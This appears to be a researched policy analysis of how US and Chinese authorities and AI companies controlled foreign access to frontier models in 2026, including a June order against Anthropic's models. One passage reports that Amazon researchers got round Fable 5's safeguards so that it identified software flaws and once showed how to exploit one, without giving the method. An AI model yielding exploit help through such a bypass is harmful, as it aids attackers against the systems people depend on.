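The European Commission had no access to Mythos either. *OpenAI is offering Europe access to its cybersecurity AI model* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered the EU GPT-5.5-Cyber on 11 May, while Anthropic had made no similar offer. Anthropic had also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that the EU would "ensure" it got Mythos, if needed, once its new enforcement powers began in August.

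ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos, by 10 September. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that the agency got access after negotiations. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) puts the delay at three months. TecnoAndroid's *Mythos 5 di Anthropic sotto esame ENISA* puts it at five, counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, and reports that ENISA got OpenAI's Astra about a week after its launch. It is unclear whether that access included the cyber functions OpenAI reserves for its testers.

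The timing suggests that the law helped ENISA get access to Mythos. The Commission gained its powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It has not said whether Anthropic received one. But the spokesman had predicted in May that the powers would make a difference, and ENISA got access less than six weeks after the powers took effect. This fits the institutional account, though by then Washington had also become more willing to let foreigners use Mythos.

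Australia's security agencies got access to Mythos Preview around the beginning of June and lost it two weeks later because of the US government's order, according to the Australian Computer Society's *Australia loses access to Anthropic’s most advanced AI*. When a representative of a Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos, Anthropic refused immediately, according to a *New York Times* report described in The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*.

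### Computing power and the White House

Mythos may have been scarce partly because Anthropic lacked the chips to run it for more people. In spring 2026 the White House rejected a plan to give the model to about 70 more companies. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that David Sacks and other officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

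Anthropic had a commercial reason to say so, but its later conduct supports the claim. By mid-June it said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, while it still limited the cyber functions of Mythos to a few organisations. A chip shortage cannot explain why a company would sell most of what a model can do and withhold one part. The same is true of Astra. Scarcity may have mattered more in April, when Anthropic was waiting for new capacity from its suppliers.

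The White House's objection is better evidence of outside influence. Although it was not a legal order, Anthropic announced no large expansion until June, after what it described as weeks of close work with the government, its partners and the security industry. That expansion was about twice the size of the plan officials had rejected, which suggests they were open to persuasion about its size. OpenAI also agreed to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 that month at the administration's request, according to Mondaq. Companies have good reason to treat such requests as more than advice, because the government can impose export controls within hours.

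TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model* claims that the White House controlled all access to Mythos abroad and that the Commission had to ask the White House for permission. That would explain why Europe waited, but it is then hard to see how OpenAI could offer the Commission a comparably capable model in May. Officials may have treated the companies differently because Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. If officials treated them the same, Anthropic chose to make the EU wait.

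### Amodei and Altman

Amodei called for technological sanctions on China well before the ownership rule, particularly after DeepSeek released a model that impressed Silicon Valley, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026) notes that Altman, by contrast, has encouraged the government to promote American AI worldwide. Yet OpenAI cut off Chinese developers fourteen months before Anthropic adopted its ownership rule, which suggests that the two men's beliefs did not decide which countries their companies served.

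That counts against a purely personal explanation. Both companies answer to the same government and face similar legal risks in China, and Anthropic's terms cite such risks as a reason for excluding some countries. Amodei's views still help explain why Anthropic restricted Chinese-owned companies abroad, since he held them before the decision and the company's announcement repeats them. In the announcement, Anthropic also calls for strong export controls, which would make its competitors bear some of the same costs.

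The two companies also became more alike on cyber capabilities. In April OpenAI promised wide access, while Anthropic chose about fifty organisations. By September OpenAI had also limited its strongest functions to a small group of testers, after rating Astra as Critical in its own evaluations. Altman was still in charge, so the model's abilities explain the change better than his beliefs do, although government pressure had grown too.

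OpenAI's tiers, which released most of the model and restricted the rest, also suited different parts of the company. Its safety rules called for stronger protections, while its new chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic, had made sales of defensive cybersecurity a main priority. This fits the organisational-role account, but there is no public record of what the safety and sales teams argued.

### Safety as a sales argument

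Critics can point out that each limit also had commercial advantages. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies makes it harder for rivals to copy its models. Project Glasswing put an expensive product in the hands of some of the world's largest companies, and calling a model too dangerous to sell is a striking way to advertise it. A few banks could repair their systems before their competitors, as Nagel complained. Warnings about attacks also help to sell defences, and Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales to cyber defenders as a critical source of revenue.

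The companies reply that they gave up sales and accepted delays to reduce real risks. Anthropic says it eventually wants to supply hundreds of thousands of defenders, and OpenAI says it held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. Some outside evidence supports them. The UK institute's tests showed that Mythos could carry out a complicated attack. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, also found the restriction justified in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

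A limit can both reduce a danger and help business, so a company's motives are easier to judge when the two conflict. Anthropic kept Mythos restricted in May even though OpenAI was winning goodwill in Brussels by offering a comparable model. A company that cared only about market share would probably have matched the offer, unless the White House stood in the way. The ownership rule also cost Anthropic revenue that a Chinese competitor could pick up. But Anthropic tolerated a good deal of Chinese use before it began checking identities, as one would expect if revenue mattered too.

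Foreign customers now have to consider Washington's decisions as well as the companies' own rules. After the June order, foreign banks began to diversify their suppliers because they feared suddenly losing access, according to *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*. Anthropic and OpenAI cannot remove that fear by promising to keep serving the banks.

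## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

Until 12 June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly chose their own foreign customers. That day, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The United States had previously controlled chips and, on paper, model weights, but never access to a model. The order lasted 18 days. Officials and Anthropic still disagree about how dangerous the models were, how much warning the company had, and whether its earlier quarrels with the administration influenced the order.

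### From release to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and nobody objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic itself says officials explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

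Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a way around the safeguards that made the model point out flaws in software and, in one case, show how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the government's response to Mythos, largely because he feared attacks on the financial system. Jassy told him he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading laboratory's models, not just Anthropic's. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

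Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles held an emergency meeting, according to a Politico report relayed by Digital Today. It took them about an hour and a quarter to reach Amodei by phone.

Accounts of the next day differ. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model and turned to export controls as a last resort. David Sacks wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw, and Bessent reportedly told Amodei he was making a bad decision (Fortune (2026)). Anthropic's side says the first warning of a "national security threat" came at 1 p.m. on 12 June, when an official gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat.

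The two versions are partly compatible. Officials may be counting from Jassy's warning, which would include hours they spent talking among themselves, and Anthropic could have spent the morning arguing about a flaw and still been surprised by a deadline. But the two versions conflict on whether Anthropic knew before 1 p.m. that the government wanted the models gone, which a log of the calls would settle.

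Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after the deadline. Trump had directed Lutnick to call and warn Amodei, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). When Amodei called back that night to say the order effectively meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had shut both models down for everyone.

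If that account of the call is right, the order was an export control mainly in form. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) recounts that ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of new models and explicitly barred mandatory licensing. Officials therefore had no obvious way to make a company withdraw a model from Americans. A ban on foreigners had the same effect because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones. This supports the institutional account, at least of why officials chose an export control, because the administration used a power that was available and quick, although it had been designed for a different purpose.

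### How serious was the flaw?

Anthropic objected the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that recalling models for such weaknesses would halt new releases across the industry. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a clear legal process, but that this order did not follow one.

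Anthropic later found in tests that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one. Outside experts mostly agreed with Anthropic. The company showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, and she said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, compared the order to giving Fable the death penalty for a speeding ticket. He was the first signatory of an open letter in which more than 80 security executives and specialists, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions.

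The government's case rests more on what someone else might obtain next than on what Amazon's researchers obtained. An administration official told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because they did not reach Mythos's level. A gap in the safeguards matters more when the model is stronger, and on 12 June nobody could be certain that the next attempt would produce only routine work. Anthropic replies that it deliberately made the safeguards block many harmless requests, so that a small breach would give access to something harmless.

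Anthropic's evidence for this is good, but most of it comes from the company itself. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found both the original and the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong. That would be awkward for the department, because Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments (S&P Global (2026)). The department has not published an evaluation from before the order.

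The flaw turned out to be fixable, as Sacks had predicted when he said the problem "should be easily resolved". Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. Some officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could ever get around, which no developer knows how to build, but they accepted weaker ones.

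### The list of Mythos recipients

Trust between Anthropic and the White House had broken down before Amazon's warning. A *Washington Post* investigation, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review as *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, describes a dispute over who was receiving Mythos. Some weeks earlier, Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organisations, which officials approved. The company later disclosed that about 50 more had already received access. Two White House officials said that Anthropic did not identify them for days, and that senior officials began to consider using export controls to take back the technology.

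One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other news reports suggested it was SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. Anthropic cut the company off soon after the government asked. A person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld any partner's name and said the administration first threatened export controls on 12 June.

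That last claim does not contradict the officials, who could have discussed controls for weeks without telling the company. It matters more whether Anthropic hid the expansion or was just slow to report it. On 2 June it publicly announced that it was adding about 150 organisations, which is closer to 161 than to 111. Unless the figures count different things, officials could have known by then that the list had grown, even if they did not know who was on it.

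The quarrel may explain why the order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, although Amazon's report concerned only Fable's safeguards. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, which would also fit the order's wider scope. Anthropic says the White House did not raise Chinese access in the talks about Fable and the export controls, which would mean that officials left out their strongest argument if they had evidence of such access.

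### The two legal grounds

Lutnick's order was an is-informed letter. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere, and it threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times. That article reports that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters article in the same newspaper, reports that he did. The difference is small, because Lutnick named a risk that the law recognises but did not explain why he thought it was present.

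He relied on two powers:

- The Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- BIS's regulations let it demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

Reuters cites an expert who said Commerce had never used the first power before. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, describe several other ways the order was new. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The law covers technology only as information needed for some other item, and Lutnick did not name such an item. He also treated hosted access as an export, contrary to BIS's own published advice.

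Another problem is that the second power concerns particular countries, but Lutnick used it to require licences for the whole world, which affected a bank in London and a French engineer in San Francisco. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave some factual basis for fears about foreign military intelligence. But those fears would justify keeping the models from China and Russia, and Anthropic already refused customers in China.

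The first power has no such geographical limit, but the Act requires an interagency and public notice process before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Kessler later told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that is-informed letters do not need one. His answer is reasonable for the second power but does not address the procedure for the first.

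Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He also questioned whether it could survive a First Amendment challenge, because courts have treated published computer code as speech. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to annul the order. Commerce lifted the order soon afterwards, which left the court with much less to decide.

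### Positions and posts

The reported positions of the officials mostly match their jobs.

| Official or agency | Responsibility | Reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, CIA, National Security Agency | Military and intelligence | Pushed for export controls |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury Secretary | Led the response to Mythos and pressed Amodei on the calls |
| Sean Cairncross | National Cyber Director | Took part in the calls and the later technical talks |
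| Howard Lutnick | Commerce Secretary | Largely sidelined at first, then signed the order and negotiated its end |
| David Sacks | Adviser on AI | Said the administration acted "reluctantly" |

Herrera and Nolan report that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out. Others in the administration urged caution, but the *Post* does not name them or their departments. The organisational-role account should predict who opposed the order as well as who supported it, so the *Post*'s report allows only a partial test.

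Bessent's role fits his post, because banks were among the most likely targets of a cyberattack. Lutnick's is harder to interpret. He told Amodei that the goal was to get the models offline, but within days an official was complaining that Lutnick presented himself as a friend of Anthropic who was trying to save an innovative American company. This behavior would fit a Commerce Secretary who carried out the President's order and then took up his department's usual concern for exporters, but it would also fit someone who had been left out of the debate and saw a chance to become important. There is no evidence that he argued against the order before he signed it.

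Sacks has accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to get regulation that favors it, and he generally wants AI to develop faster. So he could dislike both the company and the order. But he wrote "reluctantly" while publicly defending the order, so the word is weak evidence of what he had advised in private.

The security agencies got the order they wanted, but no department had a formal chance to argue for or against it, because an is-informed letter skips the reviews and appeals that a licence application goes through. The agencies had to exert their influence through the White House, where Trump made the decision.

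### Two steps back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic held virtual meetings with officials that weekend and arrived in Washington on Sunday night. One official took the delay as a sign that the company did not consider the matter an emergency. By the following Tuesday the talks had stalled. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) cites people familiar with the negotiations, who said the talks later moved forward with Tom Brown, another of Anthropic's founders, meeting Lutnick and other officials, while Amodei took a hands-off role that reduced friction. This partly supports the leadership account, but Anthropic was also building the new filter during those two weeks, and a repair would have helped whoever was negotiating.

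On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the list at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed under the order, although it had more safeguards. A plausible reason is that officials could check a hundred known organisations but not the members of the general public who would use Fable 5.

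Until that day, the order had also shut out Anthropic's foreign engineers while the company was trying to repair the model. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading American laboratories are foreign-born. Some of them will have become citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule does not cover. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models at every laboratory, but dropped the idea after companies objected (*Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Homeland Security News Wire).

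Lutnick lifted the rest of the order on 30 June. DW reports that his letter tied this to Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, deal with them and cooperate with the government. Anthropic agreed to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious weaknesses quickly and set aside computing power for government research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for how serious a weakness is. The scale would rate a weakness by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how hard it is to find. If officials and Anthropic had shared such a scale on 11 June, they could have argued from the same criteria.

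After that date, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to anyone, but it had restored access only to the American organisations approved on 26 June. It said it was coordinating with the government before adding other partners at home and abroad. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* is therefore correct that Commerce cleared both models at once, and The National Law Review was also correct when it wrote in July that only approved American institutions could use Mythos. Access was still limited by an informal understanding with officials and by Anthropic's own decision not to sell Mythos generally. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 by September. Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, was still available only to vetted partners that month, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures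 and safeguards* (2026).

### The Pentagon quarrel and OpenAI's GPT-5.6

Anthropic had been fighting the administration for months. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never given an American business. Anthropic sued, and in March a court temporarily blocked parts of these measures.

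Sacks denies that this quarrel had anything to do with the June order. A fair test of his denial is how the government treated OpenAI, which soon had a comparable model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Cairncross's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of partners approved by the government. OpenAI agreed and gave it to about 20 organisations on 26 June, but said it did not want this kind of government control to become normal.

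The general release followed on 9 July. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) write in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that customers first needed clearance from the government. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official later said that "no such permission is required or granted". The official was legally right. But Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process, so they had some reason to comply with a White House request.

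The delay of GPT-5.6 shows that the administration's worry about powerful models extended beyond Anthropic. The delays were similar, at 13 days for OpenAI's general customers and 19 for Fable's. But OpenAI received no threat of prosecution, did not have to withdraw a product people were using, and could let its foreign employees keep working.

Some of that gentler treatment has an innocent explanation. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6, and it agreed to the administration's request. It had also just seen what happened to Anthropic when it argued. Nobody knows what the administration would have done if OpenAI had released the model first and then refused to withdraw it.

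What officials said at the time is better evidence of ill feeling. "They screwed us," one told Axios, explaining that colleagues who had wanted to give Anthropic a chance were now questioning it. But the same administration had worked with Anthropic on the first release of Mythos in April and approved 111 recipients afterwards, which it would probably not have done if it was looking for an excuse to punish the company. The Pentagon quarrel probably did not create the concern about Fable, but it may well have made officials less patient with Anthropic's explanation. They might have let a more trusted company fix the problem over a few days.

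### Reactions abroad

The order treated allies and enemies alike, which is a problem for both the strategic and the regime-type accounts. Over lunch at the G7 summit in France the following week, with Trump and Amodei present, President Emmanuel Macron warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that relied on them. *Sovereign by necessity?*, by the University of Surrey researchers Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without notice and had no remedy in their contracts.

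Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, thought the order contradicted the American AI Exports Program. He told Axios that the strategy behind the programme was evidently "no longer relevant" to decision-makers, as reported in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote that a lasting restriction would be bad news for American technology firms, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026).

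Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that such orders drive buyers to other suppliers. They cite three models that appeared soon after the shutdown, from the Chinese company Z.ai, the city government of Rio de Janeiro and the Japanese company Sakana, which advertised its product as free from "the risk of export controls". They consider none of this a coincidence. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, was encouraging customers to use open-weight models to control their own fate.

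Graylin and Rosenwasser's evidence is stronger on sellers than on buyers. Nobody can train a leading model in a day, so only the timing and advertising of Z.ai's 13 June release can have been a response to the order. They also report that Chinese open-weight models had reached about 61 percent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. But they were writing less than three weeks after the order, and the share had been climbing since late 2024, so nearly all of the rise must have other causes.

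Buyers also have fewer alternatives than this argument suggests. The United States and China together control about 90 percent of the computing power behind the leading models, so most countries cannot build an equivalent. The substitutes are also much weaker at the work that made Mythos valuable. British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, a new Chinese open-weight model, 41 tasks that involved attacking a web browser's software. It achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of them, while the best closed models averaged about twenty. A company that wants Mythos to find holes in its defences therefore cannot switch suppliers as easily as one that uses AI to write letters.

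The commercial damage is therefore likely to be slow and to mostly affect ordinary products. A government that believed Fable could help someone attack the banking system might accept that damage for 18 days. The loss of trust is harder to justify on security grounds, because it came largely from shutting out friendly countries that were not part of the danger Lutnick described.

### Proposals for graded access

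One way to avoid such a blanket ban would be to decide in advance which countries may use which capabilities. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that the United States will move towards this. Biden's Diffusion Rule would have given countries different levels of access to chips, whereas the new arrangement would give them different versions of the same hosted model. Most countries could use ordinary models freely, close allies might get the strongest ones late or under supervision, and some capabilities might never leave the United States. The article compares this with fighter aircraft, which America has sometimes sold to allies in less capable versions. Unlike with aircraft, however, the supplier can change or withdraw a hosted model long after the sale.

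The article recommends that Washington negotiate the terms of access with its allies before more emergency orders set them by accident. Allies would need to know what determines their level of access, when they could lose it and how they would be protected from sudden withdrawal. In return they would accept common security standards, report incidents and stop the technology from being passed on. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend negotiated guarantees, but they advise smaller countries to keep open-weight models in reserve and share computing facilities with their neighbours in case the guarantees fail.

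So far the United States has varied access by organisation more than by country. The lists for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 named particular users, and Anthropic restored Mythos to American users first. Varying access by country would also require a reliable way to tell where each user comes from, and Anthropic did not have one in June.

Guarantees would be even harder to make credible. Commerce withdrew two models worldwide with a single unpublished letter, without an interagency review, ten days after the President had ruled out mandatory licensing. An ally that was promised notice would have reason to doubt the promise, because very little would stop the next Commerce Secretary from sending a similar letter unless Congress changes the law.

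## China's government: chips refused and technology kept at home

A company that switched from Anthropic's models to Chinese ones after the June order still depended on a government that could restrict its supplier. Within weeks, officials in Beijing were discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models. They were also keeping out most of the Nvidia chips that Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell, although Chinese companies had ordered more than two million.

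Four bodies come up repeatedly in these decisions:

- The Ministry of Commerce administers export controls.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, can block foreign investment.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the chip and telecommunications industries.
- The Cyberspace Administration regulates online services and data.

### TikTok's algorithm

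The Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology issue the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Steptoe's *China updates its catalogue of technologies prohibited and restricted from export* explains that the catalogue is separate from China's lists of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile technology, and covers what the state wants to control for other reasons, such as national security or the public interest. The catalogue dates from 2001. The ministries had revised it only once before 28 August 2020, when they added personalised content recommendation, the kind of software that chooses a TikTok user's next video. At the time, the first Trump administration was threatening to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business.

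A Commerce Ministry spokesman, Gao Feng, said the revision did not target any specific firm, according to CGTN's *China* (2020). This is partly believable because the revision was broad. It added 23 restricted technologies and changed the limits for 21 others, and the translation in CSET's *Revisions to the content of the catalog of prohibited or restricted technology* shows that it also covered agriculture, pharmaceuticals and machine tools. But the timing seems unlikely to be a coincidence. The ministries may have used a revision already under way to add the entries they suddenly needed.

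Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, named two of the new entries as relevant to ByteDance's planned sale of TikTok in Xinhua's *Planned TikTok deal entails China's approval under revised catalogue*. He argued that TikTok could not run smoothly after a sale without ByteDance's algorithm, and that selling or licensing the algorithm to the buyer would be an export that needed approval. According to Caixin Global's *China fights back with potential spoiler for US TikTok takeover* (2020), he suggested that ByteDance consider suspending the talks.

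That sale never went through. When a different deal closed in January 2026, ByteDance kept the algorithm. It leases a copy to a new American joint venture, which will retrain it on American users' data, according to Levine's (2026) *TikTok seals long-awaited deal to operate in US, averts nationwide ban*. ByteDance holds 19.9 percent of the venture and expects to keep control of TikTok's American advertising and shopping businesses.

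By Cui's reasoning, a lease is still an export, so Beijing had to agree to it. The catalogue therefore let the government influence the deal's terms as well as block it. However, the main evidence that Beijing agreed is that Trump thanked Xi Jinping for his approval. Duffy (2026) notes in *The deal to secure TikTok’s future in the US has finally closed* that the Chinese government had not directly addressed the final structure.

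### Manus and its founders

Unlike ByteDance, Manus had already left China. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research with little supervision. After the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round for Manus in 2025, the company closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports that the move allowed Manus's parent company to avoid American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI. In late December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion.

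Mint's *China Halts Meta’s Manus Takeover, Puts Mega Acquisition Under Investigation* reports that the Commerce Ministry soon announced a review under China's rules on technology exports, data transfers and foreign mergers. The NDRC and the antitrust regulator also examined the deal. On 27 April 2026 the NDRC prohibited foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to cancel the completed purchase. Meta said the deal had "complied fully with applicable law", according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

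A person briefed on the NDRC's thinking told the *Financial Times* that the order was mostly a warning against similar deals and a way to gain leverage before Xi met Trump, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. The person said a finished deal was hard to undo, but Beijing succeeded. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by 12 June. In August, Manus announced that it would be independent again.

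The source may still have been right about the motive. Manus's annual revenue had reached only about $100 million, which is small for a dispute between two great powers, but other founders were following the case. Small (2026), in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*, reports that the order alarmed founders who had hoped to escape both governments by "Singapore-washing", or moving a Chinese company to Singapore before selling it.

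In March, during the review, the authorities had restricted two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China. The restriction is reliably reported, and it suggests how Beijing could put pressure on a company based in Singapore with an American owner. It applied to two people in a particular investigation, so it is not evidence of a general travel ban on AI researchers.

### Limits on foreign use of Chinese models

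In July 2026, Reuters reported that officials had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies. The Commerce Ministry led the meetings and NDRC officials attended, according to the report, which The Standard carried as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The talks covered closed and open models, including some not yet released. One source said officials also considered making leaks of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law.

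All of this came from three anonymous people, who said the scope was undecided. Chinese legal experts had also raised the idea publicly in May. They proposed that developers of basic open-source tools should only have to file a notice, that more advanced technology should face a security review, and that the most sensitive models should stay unpublished or in China. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court printed a summary, which gave the proposal credibility but did not make it policy.

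On 16 October, the Commerce and Science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue. They would ban exports of six and require a licence for the other 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), a Chinese law firm. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists among the banned technologies certain software that writes malicious code and models trained on China's "core data". A company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any of three tests:

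- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

Biden's Diffusion Rule used the same number of calculations. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached that number by 20 October, and that only four exceeded two trillion parameters. The third test is much less predictable, because the draft does not name a body to rank models, and a model might qualify by being efficient to train or widely used.

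Models trained on "important data" would also need a licence. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration defines such data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The draft exempts a model if this data is publicly available, or if it makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data and the developer meets several other conditions.

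The Commerce Ministry's own statement on the draft sets out how the licence requirement would apply to different ways of reaching foreign customers.

| How foreigners would get a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Hosted access through an app or programming interface | No licence |
| A copy on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| A copy on someone else's computers abroad | Licence |
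| A new open-weight release | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Weights that are already public | No licence |

Beijing's draft lets Chinese companies keep earning money from foreign users as long as the model stays on the companies' own computers. Washington's order against Anthropic did nearly the reverse, since it treated hosted access as an export and cut foreigners off from it. The draft is also milder than the limits Reuters described in July. The ministry says it consulted the main companies before publishing, so they may have talked officials out of stricter rules, or officials may never have settled on any.

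The revision was still a proposal in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). But one part took effect at once, requiring companies to register before they sell the listed technologies to foreigners, license them abroad or pass control of them to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk reads the rule on foreign owners as extending the Manus decision to every company in the same position. The registration requirement doesn't seem to have stopped ordinary business. Within a week, a social media account run by the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and foreign licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, concludes that Beijing is making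 clear that it can shut off the flow of open models, but is not doing so.

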